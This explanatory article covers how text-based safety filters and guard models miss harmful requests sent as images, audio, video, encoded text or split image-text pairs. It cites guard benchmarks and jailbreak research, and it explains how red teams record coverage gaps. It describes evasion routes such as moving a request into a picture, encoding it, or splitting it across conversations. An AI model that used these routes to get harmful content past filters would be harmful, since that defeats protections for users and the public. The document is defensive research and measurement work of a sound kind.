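# How images, encodings and unusual formats get past text-based safety filters, and how red teams record the gaps

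## What is a text-based safety filter, and what does it mean to change a request's form?

A text-based safety filter is a classifier or set of rules that checks the text of a request to an AI system, or the text of the system's answer, to determine whether to block it. Chatbot companies use these filters to stop requests for things like weapon-making instructions or encouragement to self-harm. Many of their models now accept photographs, speech and program code as well as typed sentences. A filter built for typed sentences covers only some of these inputs, so a request it would block in one form may pass in another, even though the meaning is the same.

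### The parts of a deployed system

The main model, which writes the answers, is only one part of a chatbot. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are unsafe to store together. An input filter checks the question first. Today that filter is often a guard model, a separate and usually smaller AI model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The question mentions chemicals and danger but breaks no rule, so the guard passes it to the main model. The main model could still refuse, because developers train it to decline harmful requests, but this question is harmless, so it writes an answer. A second guard checks the answer and finds only safety advice, so the parent sees it.

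A refusal can therefore come from a guard or from the main model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) base their whole analysis on this distinction in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. In the systems they tested, a guard that judges an input unsafe returns a fixed refusal message, and the main model never receives the request. Otherwise the guard forwards the input unchanged, and any refusal then comes from the model. The two kinds of refusal look much alike to the user. A tester who counts them together will credit the filter with refusals that the model produced.

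Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one such system, the filter on Azure OpenAI, a service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Classifiers check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate what they find at four levels of severity. If a prompt is above the set level, the service returns an error. A blocked answer usually comes back empty, with a marker showing that it was filtered. The filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still goes through, and the response includes an error note. A tester who doesn't check for that note could record that the filter missed harmful content when it had not run.

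AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, need more checkpoints than chatbots. Microsoft now offers two extra ones in preview. One checks what an agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool sends back, because a web page or file can bring in content that no user typed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term defence-in-depth for stacking safeguards so that others remain if one fails. Its definition requires the layers to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Two text-only filters share a weakness because neither can read images, but if an image gets past the input filter, the model may still reply in text that the output filter can read. Some newer safeguards don't depend on reading the request's text, so they may catch a request that a text filter misses. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor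 the model while it works and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

### What the filter sorts requests into

A filter needs a policy that defines what it should stop, and most policies divide prohibited content into harm categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical list, with 12 categories in three groups. The list is part of a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI.

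| Group | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards | Nonviolent crimes, such as fraud and hacking; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual hazards | Specialized advice on elections, money, health or law; sexual content |

The categories in the contextual group cover content that is harmful in some products and fine in others, so a company can switch them off. Most of the crime categories allow answers that give information but not answers that help someone commit the crime. For example, an answer may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter and prohibits even describing the abuse.

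These definitions apply to responses, and Ghosh and colleagues instruct their human annotators to judge the response rather than the prompt. Filtering inputs is harder because only the request is available, and a novelist may word a request in much the same way as someone planning a poisoning.

The categories a filter checks for also differ between companies. Microsoft's four main categories don't include fraud, while OpenAI's moderation filter has 13 categories, two of them for advice on illegal acts. So when a filter lets a fraud request through, the first thing to check is whether its policy covers fraud.

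Guard models vary widely in quality even on plain typed English. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 text samples. The best guard, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, flagged 84% of the harmful samples, while the worst, a small model built only to detect hate speech, flagged 16%. On average, the 14 guards flagged 78% of the harmful samples involving suicide and self-harm but 43% of those involving threats.

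A high block rate can mislead, though, as Qwen Guard shows. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, the guard's block rate on harmful samples rose from 47% to 84%, which moved it from tenth place to first. But the precision figures they report imply that its block rate on harmless samples also rose, from about 7% to about 46%. The difference between the two rates, which is the filter's discrimination, hardly changed, going from about 40 points to 38. The guard stopped far more harmful text without getting better at telling it from harmless text, so most of the gain came with over-blocking, which means stopping requests that the policy allows. The exact numbers deserve some caution because all the harmless samples came from a single collection labelled by an automatic toxicity scorer, and some of them may be borderline.

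### Content and form

The content of a request is what it asks for, and its form is how the user presents it. Suppose the parent from earlier writes the question about cleaning products on paper, photographs it and uploads the photograph. The content is the same, but the form has changed, and so has the channel, which is the route by which content reaches the model. A filter that reads only typed text now has nothing to judge, or perhaps only a short typed line such as "please answer this". The main model can read the handwriting and answers as it did before. The input filter played no useful part, even though the parent wasn't trying to evade it.

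Plain typed text is the form that text filters handle best. Five other classes of form matter for the comparison:

- **Text in an image:** the words reach the model as a picture, as in a screenshot or a scanned letter.
- **Speech or video:** the words reach the model as sound or as part of a moving picture.
- **Encoded text:** a fixed rule has turned the words into other characters, and anyone who knows the rule can turn them back.
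- **Altered characters:** the text is still recognisable, but some of its characters differ from standard spelling, as they do in a typing error.
- **Structured formats:** the request sits inside code, a table or a form instead of ordinary sentences.

All of these forms have everyday uses. People who cannot type speak to their devices, office workers upload scans, and programmers paste in code and encoded data. A company that refused every unusual form would block a lot of legitimate work.

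MLCommons separates a request's content from its form when it tests systems. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the kind of harm that could result and the way an attacker tries to cause it. They call these two dimensions "complementary and orthogonal", meaning that any harm category can combine with any kind of attack. Testers therefore give a system a set of harmful requests and grade its answers. They then transform the requests, keep the same harm labels, and grade the new answers. Any drop in the grade is the effect of the transformation.

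Some attacks don't change a request's form. Maple and colleagues also cover prompts that try, in plain words, to talk a model out of its rules. A text filter can read every word of such a prompt, so if it fails, the cause is something other than the prompt's form. A request can also change form without being an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines jailbreaking as submitting prompts "designed to bypass safeguards", and the parent's photograph was not designed to do that.

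Many published safety grades cover only one form of request. The main MLCommons safety benchmark uses text prompts and text answers, and only the draft of its jailbreak benchmark adds prompts that combine text with an image. A good grade on the main benchmark is therefore evidence about 12 harm categories in typed text, but little evidence about the same categories in a photograph.

### Red teams and coverage gaps

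A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from military exercises where one side plays the enemy. In AI, the attackers may be employees, outside specialists or other AI models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company used internal and external testers to look for jailbreaks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It also ran automated red-teaming and re-tested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Each test input that a red team sends is called a probe.

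A red team can look for coverage gaps. A coverage gap is a combination of form and harm category in which a filter misses content that it would catch in plain text. For example, a filter has a coverage gap if it catches most typed threats but misses the same threats when they arrive as speech. A filter that misses most threats in typed English is bad at detecting threats, but that weakness is not a coverage gap.

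Some gaps are publicly documented. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists which types of input work with each of the 13 categories in its free filter for developers. Six categories, covering violence, self-harm and most sexual content, accept both text and images. The other seven, including hate, harassment and advice on illegal acts, accept only text. If a developer submits an image with no text, the filter returns a score of 0 in those seven categories. The zero means that the filter did not check the image for them, so it is not evidence that the image is safe. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page adds that the model behind the filter supports neither audio nor video. The filter therefore directly accepts 19 of the 52 possible combinations of category and input type (text, image, audio and video).

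This limit is specific to one product, and other filters cover more. The monitor on OpenAI's image generator checks all input text and images, and then the generated picture.

### The precedent of image spam

Email filters ran into the same problem about twenty years ago. By the mid-2000s they had become good at recognising spam from its wording, so spammers began putting their advertisements into pictures, which recipients could read but word-based filters could not. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, by Wang, Josephson and colleagues, reports that image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* reported at the time that IronPort, a security company, claimed 78% of image spam passed through first- and second-generation filters. IronPort had an interest in making older filters look bad,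 so its figure is weaker evidence than the growth in volume.

Filter makers then added software that reads the letters in a picture. Spammers responded by distorting the pictures so that the software could not read them but people still could. Spammers sent their pictures in large batches with small variations, so Wang and colleagues at Princeton built a filter that looked for near-copies of known spam pictures instead of reading the words.

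Image spam fell from nearly 52% of all spam at its peak in January 2007 to 16% by May, according to Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007). Spam as a whole held steady at around 65% of email that month, and Symantec was seeing more messages that linked to a picture instead of including it.

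## Why can a filter miss a request that the model still understands?

Word-based email filters missed picture spam because the words never reached them as text. Filters in front of AI models can fail for the same reason, and for three others. All four failures look the same from the outside, with the model answering a harmful request that the filter let through, but they need different repairs. For example, more training examples can teach a guard model to recognise an unfamiliar spelling, but they can't help it with a picture it never receives.

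| Cause | What the filter receives | Can more training of the same filter help? |
|---|---|---|
| The content never reaches the filter | Nothing, or a stand-in such as a short typed line | No |
| The content arrives in a form that the filter's training did not cover | All of it | Yes, for the forms that the new training covers |
| Each part is harmless and only the combination is harmful | The parts, one at a time | Not while the parts stay separate |
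| The filter has less computing power than the model | All of it | Only up to what a filter of that size and speed can work out |

### Content that never reaches the filter

Let x be everything the user submits and g(x) the part that the filter receives. When the parent photographs a handwritten question and types "please answer this", x is the photograph and the typed line, and g(x) is the typed line alone. If two requests have the same g(x), the filter has to treat them alike, whatever rule it applies.

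How well any rule can do therefore depends on how much g(x) differs between harmful and harmless requests. Statisticians measure that difference with the total variation distance. Pick any set of possible inputs, such as all lines that contain a certain word, and compare the share of harmful requests that fall in the set with the share of harmless requests that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set gives. It runs from 0, when the two groups look identical, to 1, when they never overlap. It also limits the filter's discrimination:

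block rate on harmful inputs − block rate on harmless inputs ≤ total variation distance between g(x) on harmful inputs and g(x) on harmless inputs

The limit holds because the inputs that a filter blocks form a set, and the filter's discrimination is the gap for that set, which can't exceed the largest gap for any set. A filter that blocks some inputs at random obeys the same limit, because it averages over fixed rules that each obey it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this standard result to software that monitors AI agents, where the limit covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to programs that try to distinguish AI-written essays from students' own.

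Suppose a filter receives only the typed line that comes with a picture, and users type one of three lines:

| Typed line | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Please answer this" | 70% | 60% |
| "What does this say?" | 20% | 35% |
| "Answer without any warnings" | 10% | 5% |

The best rule blocks the two lines that are more common among harmful requests, "Please answer this" and "Answer without any warnings". It stops 80% of the harmful requests and 65% of the harmless ones, so its discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 15 points. That equals the total variation distance, so no rule that uses only the typed lines can do better. The rule would be useless in practice because it blocks nearly two thirds of the people whose picture is harmless.

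If every picture arrives with the same placeholder line, perhaps because the app inserts it automatically, the distance is zero. Blocking the placeholder stops 100% of both groups, allowing it stops 0% of both, and tossing a coin stops about half of both. Retraining the text classifier only replaces one rule with another, and every rule scores zero. When Zhang and colleagues moved requests from text into images, two text-only guards blocked none of the harmful images and none of the harmless ones.

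An overall score can hide a zero like this. If a filter has a discrimination of 80 points on typed text, and half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests arrive as pictures behind a placeholder, its overall discrimination is still 40 points. If attackers send pictures more often than other users do, blocking every picture can raise that figure, even though discrimination among the pictures stays at zero.

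A filter that can collect samples from the same source over time may still work when the distance is small, but no number of samples is enough when the distance is zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a 2024 result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance is δ. That means roughly a hundred samples at a distance of 0.1 and ten thousand at 0.01.

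### Network monitors and the computers behind them

The bound is only an upper limit. A filter can receive all the data and still perform badly if it interprets the data differently from the model behind it. Intrusion detection systems, which copy network traffic and search it for signs of an attack, had this problem in the 1990s.

Network traffic travels in small units called packets, and a packet's effect depends on how the receiving computer handles it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a monitor has to predict that handling but often can't do so from the packets alone. If the monitor accepts a packet that the target discards, the extra data can disguise an attack. If the monitor discards a packet that the target accepts, it misses part of what the target receives. Making the monitor stricter reduces the first error but increases the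 second, so to avoid both, the monitor has to read the traffic the way the target does.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products. None detected the test attack when it arrived in fragments, although ordinary computers routinely put fragments back together. A skilled attacker could completely evade all four.

Some of these faults were omissions that a careful programmer could fix. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separated them from two deeper problems: different computers interpret the same unusual traffic differently, and some packets never arrive. A monitor can't resolve either uncertainty without outside information about the network and its machines. A guard model has a similar problem when a company uses it in front of several models. A string of odd characters may be a clear request to one model and noise to another, and the guard can't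 determine which from the string alone.

Handley and colleagues pointed out that harmless network traffic also contains plenty of strange material, so a monitor that treated anything strange as an attack would often raise false alarms. They proposed a device that rewrites traffic into an unambiguous form before it reaches the monitor or the target, and listed more than 70 corrections it could make.

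When two programs read the same input in different ways, the problem is generally called a parser differential. Ali and Smith collect 18 examples in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. In one, Android used one program to verify an app's contents and another to extract them. The two disagreed about where the data began, so the first could approve harmless data while the second extracted something malicious. Each program may look free of bugs until someone compares the two. Mathematicians can prove that two programs will always agree only if the input format is simple enough, and some security researchers have proposed keeping formats that simple. Chatbot developers can't do this because their users write in ordinary language and upload photographs.

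### Forms that training did not cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of this kind of disagreement in language models, which it calls mismatched generalization. A model first trains on a huge and varied body of text, and picks up many abilities that nobody set out to teach. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller, less varied set of examples, so it doesn't cover every form of request the model can understand. When a harmful request comes in one of the uncovered forms, the model may understand it and answer without refusing.

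Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker model can be safe because it doesn't understand a request. They gave several models 32 harmful requests in many forms. With one kind of encoded text, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear answer 91% of the time, mostly because it couldn't read the request, and a harmful answer 3% of the time. The more capable GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse harmful requests written in it. It gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain text.

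Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play attack in the study. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it was partly reacting to the role-play format. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked.

These were early models, and Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because the models' makers kept the training data private. They also described a separate failure that can happen in plain English, when a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

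Their account concerns the main model's own refusals, but guard models learn from examples too. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that guard models learn from failures people have already observed, and that their behaviour can change when the surface form of an attack changes. Unfamiliar forms are a particular worry for defence-in-depth because, if the guard and the main model both learned about harm mostly from plain text, the same form may get past both.

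But this cause is easier to fix than a missing picture. An encoding that anyone can reverse loses no information, so the total variation distance between harmful and harmless requests is the same after encoding as before. A good rule for telling them apart therefore still exists, but the filter hasn't learned it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a guard blocked at most 30 of 100 encoded requests, but 98 when it was given the same requests in plain text.

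Later work has mostly supported the idea of mismatched generalization without settling it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for it.

Park and colleagues trained a classifier to read the internal activity of LlavaGuard, a safety model for images, and label inputs as harmless, openly harmful or implicitly harmful. It was right 91% of the time on a random sample of test inputs, but only 33% of the time on groups of inputs excluded from its training, which is no better than guessing among the three labels. A second classifier, built to isolate how image and text interact, scored 98% on both tests. LlavaGuard's internal activity therefore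 contained the information needed to classify the excluded groups, but the first classifier had learned to rely on something else that didn't generalise to them.

### Harmless parts that combine into something harmful

Suppose the parent photographs two bottles of cleaning fluid and types "What happens if I mix these?" The text could be about paint or pancake batter, and the photograph contains no question. Only the two together show that the parent is asking about a dangerous reaction. The parent's question is innocent, but a harmful request can be split between text and an image in the same way.

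The bound explains why separate checks do badly here. In a simple example, users type line A or line B and attach picture 1 or picture 2, and all four pairs are equally common. A with 1 and B with 2 are harmless, while A with 2 and B with 1 are harmful. Each line and each picture then appears equally often in harmful and harmless requests, so the total variation distance is zero for the text alone and zero for the pictures alone, but 1 for the pairs. Running a text filter and an image filter separately, and blocking a request when either one flags it, would achieve a discrimination of at most 50 points, and only by blocking half of the harmless requests. A single filter that classifies each pair as a whole could reach 100.

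A system that receives both an image and text may still use only one of them. Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that accepts both. For inputs whose harm depended on the combination, the classifier put the probability of implicit harm at 0.81 on average. Without the picture, the figure was 0.82, so the signal barely depended on the picture. In LlavaGuard, by contrast, the score from the classifier built to isolate the interaction fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without the picture. These results cover two fairly small models and one kind of harm, but they are reason enough not to assume that a filter with image input evaluates the combination.

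*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes users who split a request into harmless components, ask for each in a separate conversation and assemble the answers afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole request, even if every word is in plain English. But the user has to know how the components fit together, which is sometimes most of the difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model will supply any letter of the alphabet, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what to spell.

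### Filters with less computing power than the model

Guard models are usually smaller than the models they protect, because a company with an equally capable guard could use it to answer the questions and drop the main model. But a weaker guard may be unable to understand a request that the main model understands. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model, a principle they called "safety-capability parity".

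*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this point using time-lock puzzles. These are quick to set because the setter has a shortcut, but slow to solve because the solver must do a long series of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Extra computers therefore don't speed up the solving. If a puzzle takes a million steps, a model that can run a million steps will solve it, but a filter limited to a hundred thousand will not.

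In the proof, a puzzle conceals a harmful instruction inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones, so its discrimination is close to zero. The prompt contains all the information needed to tell them apart, and a slower filter could use it, so total variation distance is not what limits the faster filter here.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. Innocent prompts must be varied, because otherwise a filter could keep a list of them. And the model must recover the hidden puzzle, solve it and obey the result. Ball and colleagues designed a theoretical model that does this for the theorem, and they accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a flaw in Ethereum's smart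 contracts that once seemed theoretical, but that attackers used to steal over $60 million in 2016.

The warning is fair, but the proof shows only that some models exist that no fast filter can protect. It doesn't show whether the chatbots companies sell are among them, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model's internals cannot make the model safe.

Checking the answer instead of the prompt only partly avoids the problem. Ball and colleagues have a similar theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more time than the model. The theorem also relies on a specially built model and a definition of harm under which an innocent-looking answer counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it.

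### Limits on filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues describe limits that apply however fast a filter runs. They considered filters that judge what a text means, as guard models try to, instead of checking it for listed words. Their first argument is about programs, which many models can both read and write. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no filter can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is harmful. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they add that virus detection has remained hard anyway.

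Their other argument does apply to texts of limited length. If a model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, and the user can undo it without the model, then any forbidden answer could be disguised as any permitted one. A bread recipe, for example, might contain a forbidden answer in a code that only the user knows. If the filter must block every text that could carry forbidden content to somebody, it must block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other text. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit all outputs or none.

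That argument shows only that a harmless-looking answer could be a harmful one in disguise. Almost every bread recipe is just a bread recipe, so a filter that allows them will be wrong only occasionally, which a company that measures block rates can accept. The assumption about the model was also doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in simple arithmetic, though a model that can run code comes closer to meeting it. The result covers only filters that check the answer alone. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instructions for the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues give no impossibility proof for input filters in general, and they did not consider methods that read a model's internal activity, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers.

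These theorems show that a filter will fail for some model, program or code, but they don't give a failure rate. A filter with that weakness can still stop most of the harmful requests that people actually send. The theorems are also no excuse for ordinary gaps. The two text-only guards that blocked no images failed on plain writing in a picture, with no puzzles or secret codes.

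## How much do filters miss when the request is in an image, speech or video?

A text-only guard can miss every harmful request that arrives as an image, even when the words are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They sent each request once as typed text and once as an image of the same words, accompanied by a fixed typed line that pointed the model to the image. They didn't encode or disguise anything, so the channel was the only difference. They did the same with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 "hard" ones, which are harmless but tend to set off false alarms.

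| Guard | Channel | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Hard harmless requests blocked (of 100) | Ordinary harmless requests blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (reads text) | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard (reads text) | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
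| GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Neither text-only guard blocked any of the requests once the words were moved into an image, so any refusals of those images came from the main model. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 harmful requests as text and 99 as images.

### Why the harmless pictures matter

The two text-only guards blocked none of the 300 pictures, 200 of which were harmless. If the test had included only harmful pictures, this result could have been mistaken for poor judgement, which better training might improve. The harmless pictures showed that the guards' decision never changed, even across very different inputs. A guard that examined every picture and was far too lenient would produce the same result, but Zhang and colleagues could rule that out because their software removed the picture before calling these guards.

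GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the 100 harmful pictures, but this proves little by itself, because a guard that blocked every picture would have scored 100. It blocked only 11 of the ordinary harmless pictures, which shows that it was telling harmless pictures from harmful ones. It blocked 81 of the hard harmless pictures, but also 76 of the same requests as text, so the picture format was not the main cause of these wrong blocks.

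The harmless pictures would have mattered just as much if a text-only guard had flagged the fixed typed line as unsafe. The guard would have blocked all 100 harmful pictures, and a tester with no harmless pictures would have recorded perfect coverage.

The guards' zeros come from receiving only the typed line. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both date from 2024, but a newer or better text-only guard would receive the same input. The result depends on how a company connects the parts. It could, for example, run software that extracts the words from a picture and passes them to the text guard. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about systems built that way, or about commercial guards that a tester cannot inspect.

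### Pictures and text that are harmful only together

Each of those pictures contained the whole request in words, so a guard that could read pictures could judge the request from the picture alone. Models do much worse when only the combination of picture and text is harmful. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like", which together suggest that the user may be thinking about suicide.

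Palaskar and colleagues at Apple collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries covering 15 harm categories. People labelled the photograph, the query and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. A borderline pair touches on a harmful subject for an educational or informative purpose, and a model should answer it. The researchers then gave the pairs to 17 models and asked for the same three labels, which is close to a guard's job.

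Five of the models were right about 90% of the time when the photograph, the query and the pair were all unsafe. When the photograph and the query were each safe and only the pair was unsafe, their accuracy was between 20% and 55%. Guessing at random among three labels would give 33%.

That range is imprecise because it probably rests on only about 40 pairs. The study's agreement figures include 126 comparisons between graders for this pattern, and three graders produce three comparisons per pair. With so few pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 40% could easily score anywhere from 25% to 55%. The ranking of the five models therefore means little, but the drop from 90% is too large to be chance. Doubtful labels don't explain the drop either, since two graders agreed in 83% of these comparisons, compared with 79% for the openly unsafe pairs.

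The accuracy figure also differs from a block rate because it counts an unsafe pair labelled "borderline" as an error, even though a company could send borderline pairs to a second check instead of letting them through.

Some errors on pairs come from misjudging the photograph or the query alone. A model that doesn't recognise a weapon in a photograph, for example, will probably misjudge any question about it. Palaskar and colleagues therefore also had models label the photographs and queries separately. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both parts correctly but failed to combine them. Better image recognition could prevent some of the other errors.

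Newer models did better. In a simpler version of the test, which counted borderline pairs as safe, Palaskar and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines the share of harmful pairs a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o scored 54%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both 75%. Human graders scored 91%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the range of 20% to 55% probably understates what current models can do.

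*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of guards, found a similar weakness. It combined 37 public collections into a benchmark of 183,977 samples and tested seven general models and eight dedicated guards on it. All 15 accept text, images and audio, and most accept video. One of the collections, SIUO, pairs pictures with sentences that are safe separately but harmful together. On average, the 15 systems caught 39% of these pairs. Scores ranged from 5% to 73%, with the highest from the guard GuardReasoner-Omni-7B.

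But GuardReasoner-Omni-7B also flagged 21% of ordinary, harmless questions about pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without special training as a guard, caught nearly as many of the harmful pairs (71%) and flagged only 2% of the same harmless questions. Google has since released newer models. So a system can detect this kind of harm fairly well without flagging everything, although most systems in the study did not do both.

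### Models that give too much weight to the text

Some failures on image-text pairs may happen because a model barely uses the image, as Park and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-9B. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models for this with 7,405 image-text pairs. Of these, 1,087 test whether a model responds safely when the danger is clear only from the image and text together. Another AI model, GPT-5-Nano, judged the main model's own behaviour.

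For 13 of the models, Liu and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite each request's picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. Twelve of the 13 gave fewer safe responses to the original image and text than to the rewritten sentence. The average change across all 13 was a fall of about 7 points, and the largest fall was nearly 14.

All 13 models also wrongly refused more harmless requests in the image version. Another part of the benchmark tests this with 296 requests that contain alarming words but that the picture shows to be innocent, such as a question about violence in a game. Twelve of the models also answered more of the harmful requests in the image version, so the picture did not simply make them more cautious.

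These differences are much smaller than the fall from 100 blocks to 0 in Zhang and colleagues' test, because these models do receive the picture. They are also harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues kept the words identical, while a rewritten sentence may be easier to judge if it states the danger more plainly than the original pair did. Many of the unsafe responses also had nothing to do with pictures, since Gemini 2.5 Flash responded safely to only about 63% of the text versions, compared with 55% of the image requests.

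A third part of CSR-Bench shows more directly that text can override a picture. Liu and colleagues asked factual questions about images that contained the answers, then added a false statement that sounded like common knowledge and left the images unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 16 models on this part, answered 62% of the questions correctly without the false statement and 45% with it.

Guards also often flag harmless requests because the wording is familiar. Wang and colleagues paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions worded like known attacks, and the 15 systems flagged 46% of these pairs on average. The rate ranged from 2% for OmniGuard-3B to 89% for Phi-4-Multimodal. But OmniGuard-3B also had the lowest score on SIUO, at 5%, so it avoided false alarms partly by missing harm.

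### Guards for speech and video

Some AI video generators now accept text, pictures, sound and video clips together and produce a new video with sound. For *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,024 harmful requests for such generators, covering all 11 combinations of two or more of these input types. The requests fall into five harm categories of about equal size: violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and politically sensitive content.

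They tested eight existing guards on the requests. Six of these can read only some of the channels, and they caught between 9.72% and 59.58% of the requests. Each of these guards received only the channels it supports, and it skipped a request if it could read none of it. Jiang and colleagues counted the skipped requests separately, so it is possible to see how much of each score they account for:

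| Guard | Channels it reads | Requests skipped | Caught, of all requests | Caught, of requests not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 39% | 36% | 58% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 39% | 32% | 53% |
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | Text and images | 12% | 34% | 38% |
| Shieldstral | Text and images | 12% | 40% | 45% |
| SingGuard | Text and images | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| SafeWatch | Video, with any text | 50% | 10% | 19% |
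| Qwen3-Omni | All four | 0% | 61% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 0% | 71% | 71% |

Skipped requests explain a large part of the text guards' low scores, but little of Nemotron-Guard's. The last column still reflects some missing input, because a guard may read a harmless sentence without receiving the harmful sound that came with it. SingGuard, for example, caught 96% of requests that combined text and images, 60% of those with text and sound, and 46% of those with images and sound. Like the zeros in Zhang and colleagues' test, the skipped requests result from the guard's interface, so a newer guard that accepts the same types of input would skip them too.

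Qwen3-Omni and GuardReasoner-Omni received every part of the requests and still missed more than a quarter of them. One reason is that adding harmless material can make them miss the harmful part. Jiang and colleagues combined each of 100 harmful items, such as a sentence or a clip, with one, two and then three harmless items. Qwen3-Omni's block rate fell from 79% to 60%, and GuardReasoner-Omni's fell from 73% to 56%.

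GuardReasoner-Omni blocked 86% of openly harmful requests and Qwen3-Omni blocked 74%, but GuardReasoner-Omni also flagged more harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues made 550 harmless requests by removing the harmful parts from openly harmful ones. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 24% of these and Qwen3-Omni flagged 10%. Discrimination, the difference between a model's rates on harmful and harmless requests, was therefore about 62 points for GuardReasoner-Omni and 64 for Qwen3-Omni, so GuardReasoner-Omni's lead disappears on this measure. The comparison is approximate because the harmless requests came only from harmful ones with three or four parts.

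Seedance 2.0, one of the four generators in the study, is a commercial service with its own safeguards. It refused about 35% of the harmful requests and produced the intended harmful video for 34%. For the rest, it made a video that didn't show the intended harm. The overall rate of 34% hides a wide range, from 6% for requests combining images, sound and video to 66% for those combining text, sound and video.

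AI models also have difficulty checking the finished video. Three human experts watched all 32,592 videos that the four generators produced and judged 76% of them harmful by majority vote, compared with 49% for three AI models. All three experts agreed on 96% of the videos, while all three AI models agreed on only 62%. The AI models sometimes missed harm that came from picture and sound together, or from writing inside the video. An output filter built on one of these models would probably make similar mistakes, and a benchmark that relied on them would understate how often attacks succeed.

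*Omni-UBench* separates the channels more cleanly, because it includes requests that use only one. The 15 systems caught the following shares of harmful requests on average:

| Channels in the request | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| Text | 86% |
| Images | 89% |
| Audio | 90% |
| Video | 42% |
| Text and images | 83% |
| Text and audio | 87% |
| Text and video | 76% |
| Text, images and audio | 89% |
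| Text, video and audio | 93% |

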